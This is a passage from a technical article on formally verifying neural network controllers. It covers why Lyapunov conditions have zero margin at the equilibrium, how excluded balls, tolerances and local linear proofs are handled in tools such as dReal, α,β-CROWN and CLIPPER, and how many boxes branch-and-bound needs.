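The max(x, y) network is small enough to work out by hand. The function f(x, y) = 1 + δ − max(x, y) has margin δ on the unit square. Input splitting halves the longer side of the box each time, starting with x, and activation splitting fixes the neuron ReLU(y − x) as active or inactive.

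| Margin δ | Boxes closed, input splitting | Subproblems closed, activation splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 27 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 37 | 2 |
| 0.00001 | 48 | 2 |

With input splitting, each tenfold reduction in δ adds about ten boxes. The minimum of f lies along two whole edges of the square, which could have made the number of boxes grow like 1/δ. It grows only logarithmically because the bounds are exact wherever the neuron is stable, so only boxes at the corner where the diagonal meets both edges need many splits. Relaxed clipping would remove roughly a third of the boxes, but the corner box would still have to shrink to a width of about 2δ because the undecided triangle extends almost the full length of the box in both dimensions.

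## Conditions whose margin is exactly zero: Lyapunov checks of neural controllers, 2019 to 2026

For some properties, the margin is zero regardless of the network's weights. The main example comes from control engineering, where a neural network steers a physical system toward a target state. The network takes the current state as input, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and returns an action, such as a motor torque. The target is an equilibrium, meaning that a system that starts there stays there.

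To prove that the system reaches the equilibrium from every state in some region, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V. This is a quantity like energy that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path. If the state x moves with velocity v(x), then V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·v(x), and the verifier has to prove that

f(x) = −∇V(x)·v(x)

is positive at every state except the equilibrium. At the equilibrium, the velocity is zero and so is f. A box that contains this point therefore has a true minimum of zero or less. No valid lower bound on it can be positive, and the verifier splits it forever.

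The boxes around the equilibrium are also hard to close. The dynamics are zero there, and so is ∇V, because V has its minimum there. Both factors of f grow roughly in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium, so f typically grows like the square of that distance, as at a smooth minimum (γ = 2).

### Boxes outside an excluded ball

The usual remedy is to leave out a small ball around the equilibrium and check only the rest of the region. Optimization solvers use similar exclusion regions, but they prove something about a region before deleting it. In the Lyapunov check, the inside of the ball still needs its own proof.

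The number of boxes outside the ball follows from the same reasoning as for other sign queries. Suppose the equilibrium is at the origin, the region is [−1, 1]ⁿ, and f equals c·d² at distance d, where distance is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. The excluded ball of radius r is then a cube. Suppose also that the bounding gap is K·h^β with the same K everywhere.

The box-count integral K^(n/β)·∫ f(x)^(−n/β) dx over the region outside the ball then gives 2ⁿ·(K/c)ⁿ·(r^(−n) − 1) boxes for first-order bounds and n·2ⁿ·(K/c)^(n/2)·ln(1/r) for second-order bounds. As r shrinks, the count grows like r^(−n) for first-order bounds and like log(1/r) for second-order bounds.

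The table uses n = 4, the number of state variables of a cart balancing a pole, and K = 4c.

| Radius r | Boxes, first-order bound | Boxes, second-order bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41 million | 2,358 |
| 0.05 | 655 million | 3,068 |
| 0.025 | 10.5 billion | 3,777 |
| 0.01 | 410 billion | 4,716 |

Each halving of r multiplies the first-order count by 16 and adds about 710 boxes to the second-order count. In the first-order search, about 94% of the boxes lie between r and 2r.

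A first-order bound can do better than this if K shrinks near the equilibrium. For example, a system with one variable, velocity −x and V = x² has f(x) = 2x². The slope of V can be written as 2(x + 1) − 2, to imitate a network whose neurons cancel each other at the equilibrium. If the solver multiplies by x before subtracting, it evaluates 2(X + 1)X − 2X, and its lower bound on [d, d + h] is 2d² − 2h. This is 2h below the true minimum at every distance d, so covering the interval from 0.01 to 1 takes about 100 boxes. If the solver subtracts first, it evaluates (2(X + 1) − 2)·X, which gives the exact minimum, and one box is enough.

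More generally, suppose a solver computes separate intervals for ∇V and the velocity, then multiplies them. Near the equilibrium both factors are roughly proportional to d, so the gap is proportional to d·h. The boxes can then be as wide as a fixed fraction of d, so even interval arithmetic needs only about log(1/r) of them. The r^(−n) growth appears when the solver multiplies out the terms before they cancel, or when it bounds V itself with a gap that does not shrink near the equilibrium.

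### The ball in dReal

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020; first published in 2019) trains a candidate Lyapunov function V and the controller together. The solver dReal then searches for states that violate the conditions on V. Training repeats with those states added to the data until dReal proves that no violations remain.

If dReal reports that no violation exists, the result is certain. But it allows a small numerical tolerance in each condition, so a violation it reports may be spurious. At the equilibrium, f is exactly zero, so any tolerance is enough to make the condition look violated. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) gives this as the reason dReal may be unable to verify such a condition directly.

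Chang and colleagues therefore search only where x₁² + … + xₙ² is at least a small constant r², which excludes a ball of radius r. They require r to be much smaller than both 1 and the size of the state space. They also set dReal's tolerance far below r². The tolerance must be compared with r² because f grows quadratically. At the edge of a ball of radius 0.01, f is only about 0.0001c, so a larger tolerance would produce spurious violations there.

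One argument for leaving out a small ball around the origin is that states inside it correspond to physically insignificant disturbances. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* (2023) also leaves out a small region around the origin, to avoid numerical instabilities.

A proof that V falls outside the ball still limits where paths can go. If a path starts in a level set of V (all states where V is at most some value) that lies inside the checked region, V falls until the path reaches the ball. The path may leave the ball, but V falls whenever it is outside, so from then on the path stays in the smallest level set that contains the ball. This set can be much larger than the ball. For V = x₁² + 100x₂² and a ball of radius 0.01, it extends to 0.1 along the x₁ axis.

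The equilibrium may be unstable. Suppose the velocity is 0.0001x − x³ and V = x², which gives f(x) = 2x⁴ − 0.0002x². This is positive whenever |x| is greater than 0.01, so a check that leaves out |x| < 0.02 succeeds. Yet a system that starts near 0 moves away from it and settles at 0.01 or −0.01. An error of 0.01 radians may well be insignificant for a pendulum, as Chang and colleagues argue, but the controller does not bring the pendulum to the target.

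Errors in the excluded region are also easy to overlook. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, found one in the code of an earlier method by Wu, Clark and colleagues. For an aircraft model with six state variables, that method was meant to check every state whose largest coordinate was between 0.1 and 1 in absolute value. The code used the smallest coordinate instead, so it skipped every state with any coordinate within 0.1 of zero. It should have skipped a millionth of the region but skipped 47%. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could not get training to finish on this model.

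### Tolerances and level sets in α,β-CROWN

Yang and colleagues verify their own controllers with α,β-CROWN by splitting the state region into boxes. Their systems move in discrete time steps, so the margin function is

f(x) = (1 − κ)·V(x) − V(x′),

where x′ is the next state and κ is a small positive constant. If f ≥ 0, then V falls by at least the fraction κ in every step. The verifier checks f ≥ 0 only where V is below a chosen level, and it also checks that the next state stays in the region. Yang and colleagues build V so that it is certain to be positive away from the equilibrium, which removes one of the two conditions with zero margin.

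They use two forms of V. One is quadratic, so f usually has γ = 2. The other is the absolute value of a network's output, shifted to be zero at the equilibrium, plus a sum of absolute values of linear functions. This V rises linearly with distance from the equilibrium. If it falls along trajectories faster than κ requires, f also rises linearly, and first-order bounds are enough to keep the box count growing only logarithmically.

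They state no excluded region. Because the condition is f ≥ 0 instead of f > 0, a box containing the equilibrium can close if its lower bound is exactly zero. They also changed the splitting rule to favor cuts at the equilibrium, since f is close to zero around it. These cuts put the equilibrium at a corner of the surrounding boxes. The kinks of the absolute values also pass through the equilibrium, but usually at a slant to the axes, so many of them still cross the inside of these boxes and cause errors there. The cuts may therefore not be enough for either form of V. If the system is linear, shrinking a small box toward the equilibrium multiplies both f and the usual linear bounds by the same factor, so a negative bound stays negative however small the box gets.

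A tolerance avoids this problem. In an example by Li and colleagues, κ is 0.1 and the verifier has to prove only that V(x′) − 0.9·V(x) is below 10⁻⁶. The margin at the equilibrium is then 10⁻⁶, so the search can finish. If f grows like d², the tolerance has about the same effect on the box count as excluding a ball of radius 0.001 around the equilibrium. It also weakens the result, because V loses a tenth of its value in each step but may gain up to 10⁻⁶. The proof therefore shows only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵. If V is the squared distance, the system ends up within about 0.003 of the equilibrium.

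For continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out a level set instead of a ball. They check that V falls wherever its value lies between an inner level a and an outer level b, and that the velocity points inward wherever the outer level set touches the edge of the region. Every path that starts with V at most b then reaches the inner level set in finite time and stays there. Because the inner set is small in practice, they write that this "essentially proves" convergence from the whole outer set, although convergence inside the inner set remains unproven.

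Yang and colleagues report these verification times for the controllers they trained:

| System | State variables | Form of V | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | network | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | network | 39 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle observed | 4 | quadratic | 94 s |
| Flat quadrotor | 6 | quadratic | 1.1 h |
| Flat quadrotor with lidar | 8 | quadratic | 8.9 h |

In the third and fifth rows, the controller estimates the state from measurements, and the estimation errors count as additional state variables. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report box counts, so their results can't be compared directly with the formulas. The last row still makes the r^(−n) growth unlikely. In eight dimensions, a first-order bound with K = c everywhere would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ boxes to get within 0.01 of the equilibrium. A million boxes per second for 8.9 hours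 comes to only 3.2 × 10¹⁰. The bound's gap probably shrinks near the equilibrium, as it does when the factors of f are bounded separately. For a quadratic V, an error in the next state also matters less there, because V is nearly flat.

Searching for the largest provable level of V, as Yang and colleagues do by bisection, can add a second point with zero margin besides the equilibrium. As the level rises, its surface eventually touches a state where V does not fall fast enough, unless it reaches the edge of the region first. Queries just below that level have a margin close to zero at the touching point, so they are hard for the same reason as queries near a critical radius. Leaving out a ball around the equilibrium does not make them easier.

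Training also affects the amount of verification work, since both c and K depend on the networks. Li and colleagues report that training on the verifier's bounds, instead of on counterexamples alone, produced a quadrotor controller that took a fifth of the time to verify.

### A separate proof inside the ball

The missing part of the proof usually relies on the system being almost linear near the equilibrium, as in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*. The velocity is v(x) = Ax + g(x), where A is the matrix of its derivatives at the origin and g is the remainder, whose derivatives are zero there. The argument has four steps.

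1. Choose a positive definite matrix Q, such as the identity, and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. If the linear system is stable, P is positive definite.
2. Take W(x) = xᵀPx as a local Lyapunov function. It changes at the rate −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x).
3. Bound the two terms. The first is at most −q‖x‖², where q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. The second is at most m‖x‖², where m is the largest value of 2‖P‖·‖Dg‖ on a level set of W, and Dg is the matrix of derivatives of g.
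4. Check that m < q. If so, W falls everywhere in the level set except at the origin.

Both bounds contain ‖x‖², which cancels and leaves the condition m < q. This has a positive margin at the equilibrium because Dg is zero there and q is not. A verifier can therefore prove it with boxes of finite width, and the condition always holds on a small enough level set.

The Van der Pol oscillator run backward, a standard test system, has the velocity (−x₂, x₁ − x₂ + x₁²x₂). Choosing the identity for Q gives W = 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂², which changes at the rate

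−(x₁² + x₂²) + x₁²x₂(2x₂ − x₁).

The last term is at most 2.12·x₁²·(x₁² + x₂²), so W falls wherever |x₁| is below 0.68. The level set W ≤ 0.3 satisfies this condition and contains every state within 0.4 of the origin. A verifier can therefore leave out a ball of radius 0.4 instead of 0.01, which reduces the first-order count by a factor of more than 1,000.

The local function W can differ from the neural V. The verifier uses V to prove that every path enters an inner level set. If that set lies inside the level set of W, the local proof shows that the path then converges to the equilibrium. Checking this containment is another sign query, and it has a positive margin if the borders of the two sets do not touch.

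In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) use an interval-based solver outside a ball. Inside it, they linearize the system and solve a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices. They also remove the biases from their networks so that the controller's output and V are exactly zero at the equilibrium.

The linear argument fails if the linear part does not pull the system back to the equilibrium. With velocity −x³, the system converges to 0, but A is zero, so the first step has no solution. For V = x², the margin function is 2x⁴. If f grows like d⁴ in every direction, the first-order count with a uniform K grows like r^(−3n), so halving r in four dimensions multiplies it by 4,096. The argument also fails if a ReLU neuron in the controller switches at the equilibrium, because the velocity may have no derivative there. A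 single W that decreases under the matrix of every linear piece would still be enough, but it may not exist.

If a system contains only polynomials, the check does not need to exclude a ball around the origin. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) uses a solver that decides polynomial inequalities exactly, so it can handle the condition x ≠ 0 directly. Hu and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not extend to functions such as sine or tanh.

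### Proving arrival instead of convergence

Some verifiers avoid the zero margin by proving a different property. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which checks that every path reaches a goal set within a fixed number of steps and avoids unsafe states on the way. It treats all the steps as one function and applies branch-and-bound to it, splitting the initial states, later states and the controller's neurons. Because the goal is a set rather than a point, paths can end well inside it and leave a positive margin.

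CLIPPER verified six of the eight benchmark problems whose properties hold, over 20 to 50 time steps, in 0.5 to 865 seconds. No tool in the comparison solved the other two, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking problem with four. In a test limited to 96 subproblems, splitting states at later steps as well as at the start made the computed final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller.

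A path may leave the goal set after it arrives, and CLIPPER does not check for this. If the goal set lies inside a level set of a local function such as W, and both proofs use the same model of the system, then together they show that every path converges to the equilibrium. Akinwande and colleagues approximate continuous-time motion by discrete steps, so the local proof would have to use those steps too.
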